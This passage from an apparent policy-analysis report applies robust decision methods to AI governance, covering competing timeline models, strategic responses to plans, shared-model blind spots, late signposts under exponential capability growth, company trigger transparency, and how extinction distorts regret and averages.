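A first info-gap study would need a model of the system, a description of the uncertainty, and performance goals, according to *Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory* (2011), which applies the method to polluted sites. The constructed plan P had all three only because its formula was invented. For a real AI plan, the model is the hardest of the three to supply.

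### No agreed model of the risk

Water planners disagree about future rainfall, but they agree that a reservoir's level depends on what flows in and out, and they can check a model against a century of records. Nobody has comparable records of how licences, audits or treaties affect the chance of an AI catastrophe. Climate planners are somewhere in between, with well-tested physics but much less certainty about the economic damage from warming and the location of thresholds.

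One reply is a proposal by Lempert and Turner, discussed in *On Decision-Analytical Support for Wicked Policy Issues* (Linnerooth-Bayer, 2021), to run the analysis separately for each of the worldviews that divide the parties, instead of looking for a single model. People can then look for a compromise without first giving up their own view of the problem.

Sarma and colleagues describe positions on AI that could serve as starting points:

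| Position | When AI can do most valuable work | What it suggests for policy |
|---|---|---|
| Present methods are enough | Late 2020s to early 2030s | Urgent work on safety |
| Some new ideas are needed | Mid-2030s to 2040s | Steady building of capacity |
| A new approach is needed | 2050s or later | Rules for narrow AI, without overpreparing |
| The economy will change slowly, whatever AI can do | Not tied to a date | Labour policy that responds to events |

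Analysts could build a model for each position and test the same policies in all of them. Sarma and colleagues think that some investments make sense on any timeline, including technical expertise in government, better ways to evaluate AI and forums for international coordination.

This works less well for a drastic plan like a ten-year slowdown. Someone who expects powerful AI after 2050 would see mostly downsides to a slowdown in the 2030s, while someone who expects it in 2029 might consider the modest investments far too small. Separate models would show which beliefs the case for a slowdown depends on, but would not produce a policy that satisfies everyone.

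### Actors who respond to the plan

AI companies and governments can read a plan in order to get around it. This goes further than the responses in reservoir planning, where farmers and cities change how much water they take but the river does not adapt to the plan. The 2026 proposal raises the concern that companies could use a published model to predict what safety organisations will do, and reach the important officials first.

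Forecasts can have similar effects. Moore's Law began as an observation about progress in computer chips, then became a schedule that companies had to keep up with. A forecast that AI will arrive soon might attract investment and make it arrive sooner, or alarm regulators into slowing it down.

Responses like these can reverse the effect of a lever. In plan P, for example, outsiders with a tenth of the world's computing power need ten years to catch up. Suppose a longer planned slowdown drives more developers away, so that the outsiders' share is 2% for each year planned.

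| Planned length | Outsiders' share | Outsiders catch up after | Time the plan buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10% | 10 years | 5 years |
| 7 years | 14% | 7.1 years | 7 years |
| 10 years | 20% | 5 years | 5 years |

Planning for ten years would buy no more time than planning for five. An analyst who varied length and coverage independently would miss this.

The remedy is to put the responses into the model and treat their strength as another uncertainty. If the outsiders' share grew by only 1% per planned year, the ten-year plan would still gain ten years. Agent-based models and the race models could supply rules for these responses, and the Wonderland model already included future governments that reacted to a worsening environment. Anticipating responses that nobody has thought of is harder, which is a good reason to let hostile players attack a plan in a game before modelling it.

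### Planners who share a model

If many organisations adopted the same model, they would share its blind spots. Suppose five organisations each have a 20% chance of overlooking a particular danger. The chance that all five miss it is about 0.03% if their mistakes are independent, but 20% if they all rely on one model for this judgment. Even if a shared error accounts for only half of each organisation's 20%, the chance that all five miss the danger is about 10%.

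The 2026 proposal accepts this risk but holds that the benefits outweigh it. The mistakes of AI policy organisations are probably already strongly correlated. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. Shared tools could add to this. Three language models drafted most of Sarma and colleagues' own report, while human researchers directed, checked and revised the work. If many policy teams worked this way with the same few models, they might overlook the same things.

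Water and climate planners face this problem too, as in Hall and colleagues' climate study. But over decades, climate modellers have built a large community whose members check one another's work. Sarma and colleagues found only a few independent models for forecasting AI, and recommend paying people to replicate them, look for ways they fail and build competing models. For stress tests, three simple models from teams that disagree would be better than one elaborate model that everybody borrows.

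### Signposts that come late or stay hidden

The Colorado study showed that a signpost is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. AI makes this harder because capabilities can grow exponentially. Sarma and colleagues cite a finding that the length of research-like tasks AI could complete had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. If an indicator doubles at a constant rate, the highest safe trigger is

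danger level / 2^(time needed to respond / doubling time)

Companies may also have a new capability for months before anyone outside knows. The table gives the highest safe trigger as a share of the danger level.

| Situation | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| The response takes 14 months | 25% | 6% |
| The capability also stays hidden for 7 months | 12.5% | 1.6% |
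| It stays hidden for 7 months, but preparation has cut the response to 3.5 months | 35% | 12.5% |

A trigger at 1.6% of the danger level would fire while AI still looked harmless, so governments would struggle to justify drastic action. They could use this trigger to begin modest preparations, such as drafting laws and training inspectors, and save drastic measures for a later trigger.

Kolt and colleagues give a related argument for acting early. When harm spreads through connected systems, delay can multiply the damage, while the cost of precautions often grows only by addition. Suppose the damage starts at 1 and doubles every month, and precautions cost 5 a month. Waiting three months is worthwhile because it adds 7 in damage and saves 15. Waiting six months adds 63 and saves only 30. The argument depends on how fast the harm grows and the length of the delay, so it doesn't justify every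 precaution.

Remedies are often slow in water planning too, but concealment on this scale is much more specific to AI. Anyone can measure the level of Lake Mead, whereas AI companies hold the best data on how far they have automated their own research. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies measure this in a standard way and share the results with regulators or independent evaluators. That would shorten the hidden period for companies that cooperate, but not for a secret government project. According to the 2026 proposal, some signposts will probably fire only when it is already time to act, so organisations would have to prepare for many events that never happen.

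### Companies that lose by being clear

Public water agencies usually have to explain their plans, but AI companies have reasons to keep theirs vague. Mengesha argues that a company with published triggers loses bargaining power with regulators and flexibility against competitors, while much of the benefit goes to others. A badly set trigger is also embarrassing if it causes a false alarm and dangerous if it fails to fire.

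Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have nevertheless published some triggers, in the form of capability thresholds for stronger safeguards. Mengesha also wants them to explain how they would get from a warning to a decision. Some published conditions loosen a commitment. For example, Anthropic has noted that it could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them.

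Mengesha proposes limiting who can see the sensitive details and rewarding companies for good plans. A bond that a company forfeits if it fails to act on a trigger could also help, but it might have to be very large. If acting would cost the company $500 million, and the authority has a 50% chance of noticing a failure to act, the bond has to exceed $1 billion. The company could still protect its money by filing a trigger so high or so vague that it would never clearly be met. Mengesha recognises that participants might file impressive plans that they cannot or will not carry out. Regular drills would expose some of these, particularly if the organisers didn't announce the scenario beforehand.

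### Extinction in the ensemble

People survive even disastrous water shortages and can then improve the plan, but nobody could do so after extinction. Extinction also distorts the usual measures of robustness. Some climate scenarios raise a milder form of this problem.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out what governments risk when they decide whether to join a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. Humanity goes extinct if refusing turns out to be a mistake, whereas a country that halts unnecessarily gives up the benefits of advanced AI and may fall behind countries that don't sign or comply.

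Suppose the benefits are worth 10 points and extinction counts as −1,000. A treaty could also cause an extinction that would not otherwise have happened, for example by collapsing after a build-up of computing power.

| Future | Treaty | No treaty | Regret of treaty | Regret of no treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is safe without a treaty | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| AI is fatal without a treaty | 0 | −1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
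| Only the treaty leads to extinction | −1,000 | 10 | 1,010 | 0 |

If the ensemble contains only the first two kinds of future, the treaty has a much smaller maximum regret than the alternative. Adding a single future of the third kind, however far-fetched, reverses the choice, because the treaty's maximum regret becomes 1,010, slightly more than the alternative's 1,000.

Averages take every future into account, but they depend on the number assigned to extinction. Suppose there are 94 futures of the first kind, five of the second and one of the third. The treaty then averages −10, and having no treaty averages −40.5. If extinction counts as −100 instead, the averages are −1 and 4.5, so having no treaty scores higher.

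Analysts can avoid some of this by reporting extinction separately. Here extinction happens in one future with the treaty and in five without it, while the treaty loses 10 points in most of the other futures. Analysts can also report where the choice changes. The treaty has the better average if extinction is more than about 24 times as bad as losing the benefits of AI. People who could never agree on exactly how bad extinction is might easily agree that it is worse than that.

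However, the calculation depends on how many extinctions the treaty prevents and how many it causes. If the two numbers were equal, the treaty would have the worse average outcome however bad extinction was. Two people could value human survival equally and still disagree about the treaty, because one fears an unregulated race and the other fears that the treaty will collapse. Without a model they both trusted, neither could show the other which kind of future is more common.
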